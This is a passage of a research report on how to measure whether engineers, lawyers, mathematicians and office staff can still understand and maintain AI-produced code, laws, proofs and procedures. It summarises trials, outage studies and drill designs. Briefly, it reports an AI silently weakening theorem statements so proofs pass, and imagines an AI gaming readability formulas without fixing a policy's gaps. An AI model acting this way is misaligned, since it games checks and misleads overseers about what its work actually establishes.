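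Each session lasts 20 minutes. The engineers can use any notes stored with the code, since they would still have those in an AI outage, but they can't use AI. They explain what the file does and why, predict the results of two changes, and look for one planted fault. The best changes to ask about are ones that customers or managers have requested. Somebody outside the team writes the questions, perhaps from an AI's draft, and runs the code to confirm the answers. Balepur and colleagues had two students try some of their questions without seeing the code, to check that the wording didn't give the answers away. A company can do the same and drop any question that people guess too easily.

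For the explanations, Qiao and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4 is a good start:

- **0:** no explanation of how the code works.
- **1:** a wrong account of its central mechanism.
- **2:** an important error or omission, or an account of minor parts only.
- **3:** a correct but limited account of the central mechanism.
- **4:** a correct and specific account of several mechanisms that covers much of the code.

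Two people should mark each answer without knowing who gave it or whether an agent wrote the file. An engineer might pass by scoring at least 3 on one question and getting two of the other three right. The company then reports how many files both engineers passed, only one passed and neither passed, with separate figures for agent-written and human-written files.

All this takes 12 hours of engineers' time, plus preparation and marking, and still gives only a rough result. With 24 answers from the team and a pass rate near half, the margin of error is at least 20 percentage points either way, so a fall from 60% to 50% in one quarter is weak evidence of a real decline. Combining four quarters of answers reduces the margin to about 10 points, which is enough to detect a large decline.

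To prevent cramming, the company can announce the date in advance but pick the files at random that morning, and write new questions each time. Then the only way to prepare is to read all the code the team is responsible for. The company should also keep individual scores out of performance reviews, because Tavantzis and colleagues warn that people who expect to be judged on them may hide what they don't understand.

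Regular testing may change what it measures. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew the test was coming. Engineers who expect questions every quarter may likewise read agents' code more carefully. That would help the company, but it would make later scores a poor guide to teams that never test. The first round is better for comparison with other teams because nobody has changed their habits yet.

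## Measuring what maintenance costs without AI

An engineer who can explain a billing service well may still fail to repair it by a deadline. Researchers have rarely measured how long people take to make changes without AI, or what share of those tasks they fail.

### Strangers extending AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of this kind. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran in two phases between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first phase, developers added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. They submitted 76 working versions, 39 made with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each added another feature to a randomly assigned version, without using AI.

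| Outcome of the second phase | Code first extended with AI | Code first extended without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | 0.56 |
| CodeHealth score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Share of lines that tests cover | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI generally makes code harder for people to maintain. Most other evidence relies on scores, commit counts or, as in CodeThread, AI agents in place of human maintainers. In this study, people maintained the code and were randomly assigned whose code they worked on, so differences in their skill are unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

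The study could have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, which is about a fifth of the time needed by the group working on code written without AI. The second phase had fewer than the 128 participants the researchers wanted. The times were also noisy because they included setting up the software and, for some, relearning Java. One participant who reported an hour and a half thought the actual code changes had taken less than five minutes. About half of all participants took breaks, and most of those estimated their working time afterwards.

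The trial also has no usable failure rate. Of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution, and the analysis excludes them. Most of them may never have started, like most of the first-phase dropouts. But if AI-assisted code had made more people give up, the completion times of those who finished would not show it.

Developers in the first phase also used AI based on preference rather than random assignment, so the two sets of code had different kinds of authors. The AI users included more Java beginners, which should have made their code look worse if it had any effect.

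Borg works for CodeScene, and three of his co-authors work for a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development. The team registered its design in advance and published its data, so others can check the result.

### Why the result may not carry over

The participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Borg and colleagues therefore tested code that a person had guided and usually seen. In a hint of what came later, one developer using Cursor added 10,788 lines for a feature that took the typical AI user 123. About nine tenths of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library. The result had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase, but that much code can still be a burden to maintain.

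RecipeFinder is also small enough for a developer new to the code to learn in an afternoon. In a large system, developers may spend most of a maintenance task finding out which of forty services a change will affect.

The second phase of the trial tested whether people could work with AI-assisted code they had never worked on before. Its most important limit as a measure of dependence is that it could not test whether a team that lets AI write its code loses the head start it would have gained by writing the code itself.

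### Repairs after the AI is switched off

No later trial seems to have had professional developers take over code written by agents. The closest is Sankaranarayanan (2026), *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, which gave 78 novices 90 minutes to build a web page where students could pick their courses. A third wrote the code by hand. Another third could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and insert it with one click. The rest had the same AI but could insert its code only after explaining it well enough to pass a check by a second AI model.

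Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and planted a fault in each program. The page now showed a course as added before the server had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault. Each group had 26 people, and 18 succeeded in the group that had worked by hand, 6 in the group that had used AI freely, and 16 in the group that had been required to explain the AI's code.

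The gap between the two AI groups probably came from what people knew more than from the code, since both groups had used the same model and their programs had scored about equally well (92% and 89%). But the gap may overstate the benefit of explaining code in general, because the software had asked one group each time how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page keeps, and the planted fault was in how the code did this. Of those in that group who fixed the fault, 64% said the questions were the only reason they knew where to look.

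The comparison with the group that worked by hand is weaker because those participants had met far fewer of the requirements when time ran out, so they may have had less code to search. All of them were also beginners working on a program they had just made, like the students whom Balepur and colleagues asked to extend their own games. An experienced engineer might have recognised the fault at once, whoever had written the code.

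### Why the ratio of hours misleads

Let H be the average hours a maintenance task takes without AI, and A the average hours it takes with AI. The ratio H/A is an ambiguous measure of dependence because it can rise either when tasks take longer without AI or when they take less time with it.

| | H | A | H/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| AI improves | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| People become slower without AI | 25 | 5 | 5 |
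| Both become slower | 20 | 10 | 2 |

In the second and third rows the ratio is 5, but people have become slower only in the third. In the last row they take twice as long as they used to, yet the ratio is unchanged.

Real figures have the same problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen set of tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so H/A was about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). When METR (2026), the organisation behind the trial, tested ten of these developers again from August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, so H/A was about 1.22. The later figure has a wide margin of error, and even if the rise is real, the ratio can't show whether the AI had improved or the developers had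 become slower without it. Better AI is the likelier reason over such a short time, but confirming that would require measuring H on comparable tasks.

A ratio of 10 hours without AI to 2 with it still matters to a manager, even if engineers are as skilled as before. A company with ten such tasks a month needs 100 hours of engineers' time without AI and 20 with it. If it has cut its staff to match the 20 hours, a month-long outage would leave it 80 hours short. It can fix the shortage by hiring. But if H, the time a task takes without AI, has risen to 25 hours, new engineers may be just as slow, and the company would first have to find out why.

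H alone can also mislead if it covers only finished tasks. Suppose engineers complete ten changes in one year at an average of 10 hours each. The next year they complete the six easiest, at an average of 7 hours, and abandon the other four. H has fallen by 30%, but the engineers can do less than before. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, an average repair time would have covered only 6 of the 26 people who had used AI freely.

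H is undefined for some owners. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare platform, already in production, built with a coding agent by a woman who had no formal training in software engineering. She could not have built it alone. If she had to change it by hand, her failure rate would probably be close to 100%, and H would be defined only for a developer she might hire.

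A company should therefore report H and the failure rate together, comparing each with its own past, and report A separately. H may now be easier to measure than A. METR found that developers often start other work while an agent is busy, so they struggle to tell how long one task took.

### Separating bad code from lost knowledge

Suppose changes to a company's billing service used to take engineers five hours and now take ten. The code may have become harder to work on, or the engineers may know less about it. To separate these causes, the company can ask its own engineers and outside experts who have never seen the code to make changes without AI. Both groups work on code that AI wrote and on similar code that people wrote.

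The table gives invented averages, in hours per task, for four situations.

| Situation | Team, AI-written | Team, human-written | Outsiders, AI-written | Outsiders, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AI-written code is harder to change | 7.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Team doesn't know the AI-written code | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Team has no lead on any code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

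Two calculations summarise the pattern:

artifact effect = outsiders' hours on AI-written code ÷ outsiders' hours on human-written code

knowledge effect = (team's hours on AI-written code ÷ team's hours on human-written code) ÷ artifact effect

When the AI-written code is harder, the team and outsiders both take 1.5 times as long on it as on human-written code. The artifact effect is then 1.5 and the knowledge effect is 1, and the company should have the code cleaned up. When the team doesn't know the AI-written code, outsiders are equally fast on both kinds, but the team takes twice as long on the AI-written code. This gives an artifact effect of 1 and a knowledge effect of 2. The company should then have the engineers study the code, and cleaning it up might achieve little.

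In the last row both effects are 1, yet the team has lost its usual lead over the outsiders. Either its general skills have weakened or the people who knew the old code have left. Giving both groups a few tasks on code that is new to them can separate these explanations. If the team is slower than the outsiders there too, its skills have probably weakened.

Failure rates should be compared in the same way. If the team abandons a third of the changes to AI-written code and the outsiders abandon hardly any, the reason the team gave up matters more than its average hours.

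Borg and colleagues collected data only for the outsiders' half of this table. Their medians give an artifact effect of 0.79, with a range that easily includes 1. Sankaranarayanan's participants all worked on their own programs, so that study resembles the team's half. Nobody seems to have measured all four cells with professional developers, the group for whom the knowledge effect matters most.

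### Choosing the code and the tasks

The AI-written and human-written code must be alike in ways that affect maintenance, such as size, age, purpose and how often the code has changed. Otherwise, a company that gives agents its simplest jobs would wrongly conclude that AI writes unusually clear code. Age is the hardest to match, because recent code that people wrote without AI is becoming scarce. If the human-written code is three years older, the team has had three more years to learn it, and the knowledge effect will look too large.

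For the outsiders, the company can get a closer match by having an agent rewrite a few human-written functions from a description, as Patel and colleagues did for CodeThread. This doesn't work for the team's half of the table, because the team has worked with only one of the versions.

The tasks should be changes that customers or managers have asked for and fixes for faults like the double charges. Someone who won't take part should pick them before anyone knows who will do them. Each task needs hidden tests and a reviewer who doesn't know which group did the work. The company should also give everyone a working copy of the software with all the tools installed. Otherwise it may mostly measure how well people can install tools like Java.

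A time limit on each task controls the cost. If the limit is four hours, a task not finished by then counts as a failure, and the engineer notes whether it was too hard, too tedious or too long. Two people should try each task beforehand so that the limit is realistic.

The ban on AI also needs enforcing. Borg and colleagues relied on participants' own reports. Balepur and colleagues considered a complete ban so hard to enforce that they gave everyone a restricted chatbot instead. Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI in the editor and watched shared screens to check, which a company could do more easily on its own machines.

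### How many tasks, and what they cost

A small version might have eight team members and eight outsiders, each doing two tasks on AI-written code and two on human-written code. That makes 64 tasks, or 16 for each combination of group and code type.

The spread of times in earlier trials indicates how large an effect would have to be for the small version to detect it. On the 246 tasks in Becker and colleagues' trial, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower with AI, which implies that times for similar tasks typically varied by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. With the same spread, the small version would have a margin of error of a factor of about 1.5 for the artifact effect and 1.8 for the knowledge effect. It would more likely than not detect that a team had become twice as slow on AI-written code, but it would usually miss a slowdown of a third.

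The estimate of the knowledge effect is less precise because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting an effect of a given size takes four times as many tasks as it would in a simple comparison between two groups. If each person did only one task, that would mean 512 people instead of the 128 that Borg and colleagues wanted. Far fewer people are needed if each does several tasks of both kinds, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out.

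Sixty-four tasks with a four-hour limit each take at most 256 hours, half of which is the company's own engineers' time. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, the outsiders would cost up to $19,200, plus the expense of preparing and marking the tasks. Paying less may lead more people to drop out. Borg and colleagues offered a signed book, and only about a third of the people they assigned finished.

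A company that can't run all four cells should start with its own team working on AI-written code, which takes 16 tasks and at most 64 hours. That cell shows whether the company could cope without AI, and the other three help explain the result.

A yearly trial could miss a decline that affects everyone. If outside experts also work with AI every day and lose skills at the same rate as the team, hours will rise in every cell, but the comparisons between cells will stay the same. The company should therefore set aside some human-written code and repeat the same tasks on it each year, with outsiders who haven't seen them. A steady rise in those hours would point to a loss of skill well beyond one company.

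### Why METR had to change its trials

Trials like these are becoming harder to run. In August 2025 METR began a new version of its first trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers proposed each task, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for it. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

The results were hard to trust because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to join. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

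Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable. METR thinks such trials probably underestimate how much time AI saves, because they miss the people and tasks that AI helps most.

METR is now considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding back tasks they dread. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but expects that this would deter even more people. Fixed tasks suit a maintenance trial best, because a company wants to know about the changes it needs, and its engineers can't choose which faults they have to fix.

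### What reluctance shows

Fifty-seven developers took part in METR's repeat study, and METR says reluctance to work without AI seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks. Press accounts have made this reluctance sound universal. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, for example, reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part.

Reluctance shows that people expect to lose a lot by working without AI, which is part of dependence, but not that they can't do the work. The developer who expected to need 20 hours without AI still expected to finish, and the task might have taken 20 hours in 2022 as well. A may have fallen to 2 while H stayed the same. The pay cut probably put some people off too. Developers are also bad at judging how AI affects their speed. In METR's first trial, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster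 when it had made them slower.

A company could ask its engineers each year what bonus they would want for working a week without AI, to see whether those who are reluctant to do so are becoming unable to. If the bonus they ask for rises while H and the failure rate hold steady, the engineers have come to dislike working without AI but can still do it.

In a trial of maintenance, refusals and abandoned tasks are useful results, although they were a nuisance to METR, which wanted to know how much time AI saves. If engineers hold back the hardest tasks, H will look too low, so a company should count every task that somebody declined and ask why.

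### What outages can and can't add

An AI outage affects all users at once, including those who wouldn't volunteer for a study, so it avoids self-selection bias. The best-studied case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, and two studies of it have conflicting results.

*Beyond Code* compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, over four months that included Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. It found that productivity, measured by counting new projects, commits and pull requests, fell by 6.4% in Italy, and that the least experienced developers lost the most. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) looked only at the first four working days of the ban. It found that less experienced users produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced users did less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs.

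The studies covered different periods, which may explain some of their disagreement. A few days is long enough for people to finish work already under way, but too short to show what happens when they get stuck on something new. The ban also did not stop all AI use. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that people in Italy bypassed the ban by hiding their location. Neither study measured how long it took anyone to change AI-written code.

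Good data on more recent outages don't seem to exist. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* covers an outage of Anthropic's Claude on 24 February 2026, which prompted more than 4,700 error reports. The 90% figure comes from a start-up founder's remark and isn't based on any measurement. Even an accurate figure would be of little use for measuring maintenance without AI, because the sensible response to a short outage is often to wait until it ends.

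A company can still learn something from the next AI outage if it prepares to record which services AI wrote, when each fault appeared and when somebody fixed it, and whether engineers worked by hand, waited or switched to another provider. It should also count the work they postponed and finished in the days afterwards. Most outages will be too short, or coincide with too few faults, to produce more than a few useful cases.

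A planned drill is more informative. Borg and colleagues point out that airlines encourage pilots to land by hand occasionally to keep up their skills. The company could block all AI tools for two days every six months, without telling the engineers the date, and give them a set of changes to make, chosen and tested in advance. One change should be to a copy of the billing service that can't charge real customers.

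## Applying the tests to documents, proofs and procedures

Software engineers have a dated record of every change to their code, and they can run the code to see whether a change worked. People who maintain other artifacts usually have less evidence to work with. A legislature records its amendments but can't run a law to test it. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but an office procedure often has neither a history nor a test. The main tests for code still have rough counterparts for these other artifacts.

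| Test for code | Law or policy | Proof | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Amendments soon after adoption | Repairs after a definition or program changes | Changed steps, including unofficial workarounds |
| Complexity score | Size, vocabulary and citations | Length of the statement and definitions that people must read | Number of steps, hand-offs and exceptions |
| Comprehension test | Apply the rule to a new case | Explain the main idea and answer questions | Predict what happens if a step fails |
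| Maintenance without AI | Amend the rule to cover a new case | Repair the proof after a change | Run the process by hand, then change a step |

### Legal complexity as a proxy

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation "as a proxy for human comprehensibility". They describe a future in which AI systems draft and interpret much of the law, which comes to suit machines better than people. Citizens would then need AI to find out what the law requires. A complexity score could give early warning of this, but it measures legibility at most. Many accountants understand tax law even though it is notoriously complex.

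Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito developed one established way to measure legal complexity, using the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. In *Properties of the United States Code Citation Network* (2009), they described the Code as 22 million words linked by a hierarchy and a network of citations. Their *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2014) scores each of the Code's titles, which cover subjects such as taxes or public health, by what would slow down a person trying to learn its rules:

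- **Structure:** how many chapters, sections and smaller parts she has to search.
- **Language:** how varied the vocabulary is. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each word's share of the text. A text that uses four different words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that uses eight has 3.
- **Interdependence:** how citations connect the provisions, since each citation may mean looking something up elsewhere.

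Katz and Bommarito use these features to rank the titles. The ranking compares titles with one another, so it can't show whether people understand any of them. Somebody would have to test readers to find that out.

Length alone is a poor guide to how easily people can understand a law. A law may be long because it includes worked examples, while a one-line rule that allows "reasonable" fees may make no sense without years of court decisions. Cross-references interrupt reading, but they can also make laws easier to maintain, since a definition that twenty laws share by reference needs amending only once. If drafters copied it into all twenty, there would be fewer cross-references, but every copy would need amending, as with cloned code.

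Readability formulas are the easiest tests to game. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. One rule in an imaginary billing policy reads, "A customer who changes plan pays for the new plan only, unless the change falls on a billing date." It scores about 7. Ending the sentence after "only" and adding "This rule does not apply on a billing date" lowers the score to below 4. Both versions leave unclear what a customer owes if she changes plan on a billing date. An AI told to write readable rules could improve a whole policy's score this way without filling any of its gaps.

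Any effect of AI would also come on top of an older trend. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, found that federal legislation in both the United States and Germany was more than 1.5 times as long in 2018 as in 1994, growth of at least 1.7% a year. This growth was accompanied mainly by more separate provisions in the United States and by more links between provisions in Germany. Counting only provisions or only links would have made one country's law look much more stable than it was.

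No data yet seem to link a rise in legal complexity to AI. Showing a link would require recording which provisions AI drafted and comparing them with provisions on similar subjects that people drafted without it. AI might also make laws simpler, for instance by finding definitions that contradict each other.

Testing readers is slower than scoring text but more informative. A ministry could write twenty invented cases for a new benefits rule, have a panel of lawyers agree on the outcomes, and ask the officials who will apply the rule to decide the cases without AI. To test maintenance, the ministry could ask drafters to amend the rule for one new situation, again without AI, and then use the same cases to check whether the amendment changes any outcomes that should have stayed the same. A company can run both tests on its refund policy in an afternoon.

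### Proofs that nobody can read in full

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, with Claude's help, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person reading one line a second for ten hours a day would need more than 15 months to finish it. Lean's checker confirmed the proof within a day.

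Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that follows fixed logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People can therefore trust a proof without understanding it. An engineer who read the billing service's code could catch something the tests had missed. Reading a proof that the kernel has accepted adds almost nothing to its certainty, so mathematicians have one less reason to read it.

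People can understand a proof even when its formal version is huge. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995 in 129 pages, which other mathematicians studied and built on. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude has turned the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody understands the theorem any less as a result. The length of a formal proof is therefore a very poor measure of legibility, and it is better to ask whether a shorter human account exists and who can explain it.

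People can also learn to understand a proof after AI has produced it. OpenAI's 2026 results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to many problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the theorist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several leading experts and with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's models. She then gave two whiteboard talks on it and prepared a two-hour one. A simple measure of how fast people catch up would be the time from a proof's publication to the first such talk by someone who had no part in producing it. If that time grows from weeks to years, or if a growing number of important proofs never get a talk, people's understanding is falling behind what AI produces.

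Moshkovitz and her colleagues had help from AI, so the case doesn't show how long they would have taken without it. But once she can explain the proof at a whiteboard, her understanding no longer depends on the model.

A theorem also stays proved if the AI disappears, and later proofs can use it even if no one understands why it holds. TechRadar quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that formal proofs by AI are now robust enough to build on. But without AI, mathematicians could lose the ability to adapt the methods in these proofs to a new problem, which is the mathematical equivalent of a change request.

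### The STOC 2027 rules as a comprehension test

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions.

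Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions to STOC 2027. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

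STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or more if they didn't limit submissions. In November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665. The doubling is evidence that output has risen faster than the supply of expert reviewers is likely to rise, but it doesn't measure how many authors understand their papers.

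The video is a fairly weak test of whether authors understand their paper. They may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and viewers can't ask questions during a recording. A paper can also pass if only one of its authors understands it. The conference keeps the videos private, so outside researchers can't score them. STOC could still use the videos to track understanding by having reviewers grade a random sample on a fixed scale every year and publishing the totals. It has no comparable videos from before AI, so 2027 would be the baseline.

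A proposal for hiring committees comes closer to the tests for code. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty that asks departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The statement also asks departments to examine the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly than they used to, perhaps through a "chalk talk" at the board. A committee member can then ask what would go wrong if the proof dropped one of its assumptions, just as a reviewer can ask an engineer what would happen if somebody deleted a condition from the code.

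Fortnow points out that young researchers were publishing more and thinner papers well before AI, so committees had reason to favour quality over quantity anyway. He also expects authors to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge people. Chalk talks are harder to game, but job candidates are a select group who have prepared for months, so their scores would overstate how well the average author understands an AI-assisted paper.

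### The part of a proof that people still have to read

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because a checker rejects any invalid proof, however confidently the AI presents it. This is a good argument for trusting the steps of the proof, but the checker confirms only that they establish the given statement, which may be the wrong one to prove.

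Several projects have had this problem. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, found that the AI silently changed statements to make them easier to prove. The changes surfaced only at the top-level theorem.

*libshrincs* (2026) is a cryptographic library meant as a prototype for Bitcoin. Its two developers had AI write most of a proof that its signatures are hard to forge. Under the security theorem, a forger would have to break at least one of six assumptions. While writing a guide for human reviewers, one developer found that a two-line program could break four of the six every time. The theorem was true and the computer had checked it, but it gave no indication of how secure the signatures were. The developers have fixed the flaws and don't rule out others.

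According to the guide, the correctness and security proofs total about 22,300 lines, but for the security proof a reviewer needs to read only a few hundred lines of definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. A legibility score for a proof should cover only those lines. They can still be hard to read when AI drafts them. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions and statements were the main human bottleneck, and that most of its time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could read them.

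The planted-fault test also works well on the statement being proved. Somebody weakens one assumption or adds a condition that is never true, and the people responsible for the library have an hour to find the change without AI. If they can't, the proof doesn't protect them against mistakes the AI made in the statement.

### Revising a proof when the code changes

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest test of this approach so far. With Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover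 239 places where a test enters a library. They show that, in a model of a Linux system on one type of chip, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash or memory error there, though the libraries may have other bugs.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million for the average library. They are about the compiled program, the version that a computer runs. When a maintainer fixes a bug and recompiles the library, the old proof doesn't cover the new version. Somebody has to adapt it, and so far Claude has done this. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude patched the bugs it found and then wrote new proofs for the patched versions.

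Proofs about programs broke easily long before AI wrote them. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, changed how short programs were organised but not what they did, then checked the old proofs again. When they moved code into a separate function, about 2% of the human-written proofs still passed, compared with 16% to 26% of those written by three small AI models for the same tasks. Changing a single name fixed 51 of 54 broken human proofs and 58 of 85 broken AI proofs that were suitable for such an edit. The programs were mostly a few lines long, so these figures can't be scaled up to a proof of 1.5 million lines.

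Proofs can break even when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to a proof he had written seven years earlier and finding that the latest version of the proving software no longer accepted it. He knew exactly how to repair it but expected the job to take several days, which he didn't have, so he gave it to an AI agent. He used AI for convenience, since he could have done the work himself. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells proving tools.

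A larger change takes judgement as well as time. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes a proof about a garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs have finished with. The original proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to newer ones, but a new feature made that false. Codex proposed a new condition, which allows such pointers as long as the collector has a record of each one, and repaired the surrounding proofs. Wang had to decide whether the condition was the right one. After the checker had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that another part of the development still imposed the old assumption, which would have excluded the behaviour the new feature allowed.

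Someone who can revise a proof may only be able to tell whether the statement still means what it should, or may also be able to rewrite the steps by hand. Anthropic's libraries could fairly easily keep people who can check the statements, because the properties come from tests that the maintainers already had. But it is hard to see anyone rewriting the steps without AI when the libraries are 1.5 million lines each.

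Without AI, a maintainer would probably drop the proof and go back to fuzz tests. The library would still work, but without the proof's guarantee. How much that matters depends on who else still has AI. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. A maintainer who gave up AI while attackers kept it would be worse off than before either had it.

The libshrincs developers lost access to a model while they were still working on their proofs. After two weeks without progress using ChatGPT 5.5, one of them made substantial progress in two days with Anthropic's Fable. Fable was suspended on 12 June, and its replacement, Opus 4.8, was slow. A later version of ChatGPT finished the first version of the larger proof on 28 July. This was one project that switched between models, so it isn't evidence about working without AI, but it led the developers to recommend that no library in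 real use should rely on a single company's model to maintain its proofs. They haven't yet tested whether models with downloadable weights could do this work.

A library's maintainers could test this in a week. They would pick a recent bug fix, give a proof engineer two days to repair the broken proof without AI, and then give the same proof to a model they can run on their own machines. If the engineer fails and the model succeeds, the library depends on AI but not on any one supplier.

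### Bainbridge and the skills of people who watch

For procedures, the basic argument dates from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft where machines did the routine work and people watched. Operators who only watch lose the skills they need to take over, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also saw that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the process by running it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. The operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely get to practise.

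The same could happen in an office where AI agents process refunds, insurance claims or job applications. The first supervisors used to do this work themselves, so a company should score them separately from people who joined after the agents took over.

There is some recent evidence from medicine that skills fade. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they had the tool to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months may explain part of the drop. The doctors still did the procedure themselves, so the study concerns AI that assists with a task, as does the earlier experiment in which knowledge workers spent four days without language models.

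No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed people taking over a whole workflow that AI agents had been running. Claims that companies can or can't go back to manual work are currently based on guesses.

### A drill for running the process by hand

Hospitals already rehearse something similar for when electronic records fail. Staff switch to paper forms and a read-only copy of patients' recent records, carry urgent results by hand, and enter everything into the system once it is back. A drill shows whether the forms are available and whether new staff know how to use them.

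Suppose the company's AI agents handle 600 refund requests a day. They read each message, look up the payment, decide whether to refund it, and send the money. For a drill, the company turns the agents off for a day without warning the staff and has five people process requests themselves. All other software stays on, because the drill is meant to measure dependence on AI, not on computers in general. A supervisor approves payments before they go out and can end the drill if customers are at risk.

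Because people tend to take over from AI in practice when something is wrong, the company should mix in a few invented cases that are unusually hard, such as a customer who paid twice in different currencies. After lunch, it should change a rule, for example by extending the refund period from 30 days to 60. This tests whether people can maintain the procedure as well as operate it by hand.

An observer should record:

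- how long it takes before somebody completes the first refund correctly;
- how many requests each person finishes per hour, and how many decisions are right according to a reviewer who doesn't know who made them;
- every point at which staff have to guess or give up, including missing passwords and permissions that only the agents had;
- anything the agents had been doing that no written procedure mentions;
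- how long it takes to apply the new rule correctly;
- how long the company needs to clear the backlog and hand the work back to the agents without paying anyone twice.

If the five people each handle 40 requests correctly, the company ends the day 400 requests short, which hiring could fix. If they each finish 40 but get a third wrong, hiring more people with the same training won't help much. The list of guesses and missing permissions will probably be the most useful result in the first year, because the company can fix many of those problems within days.

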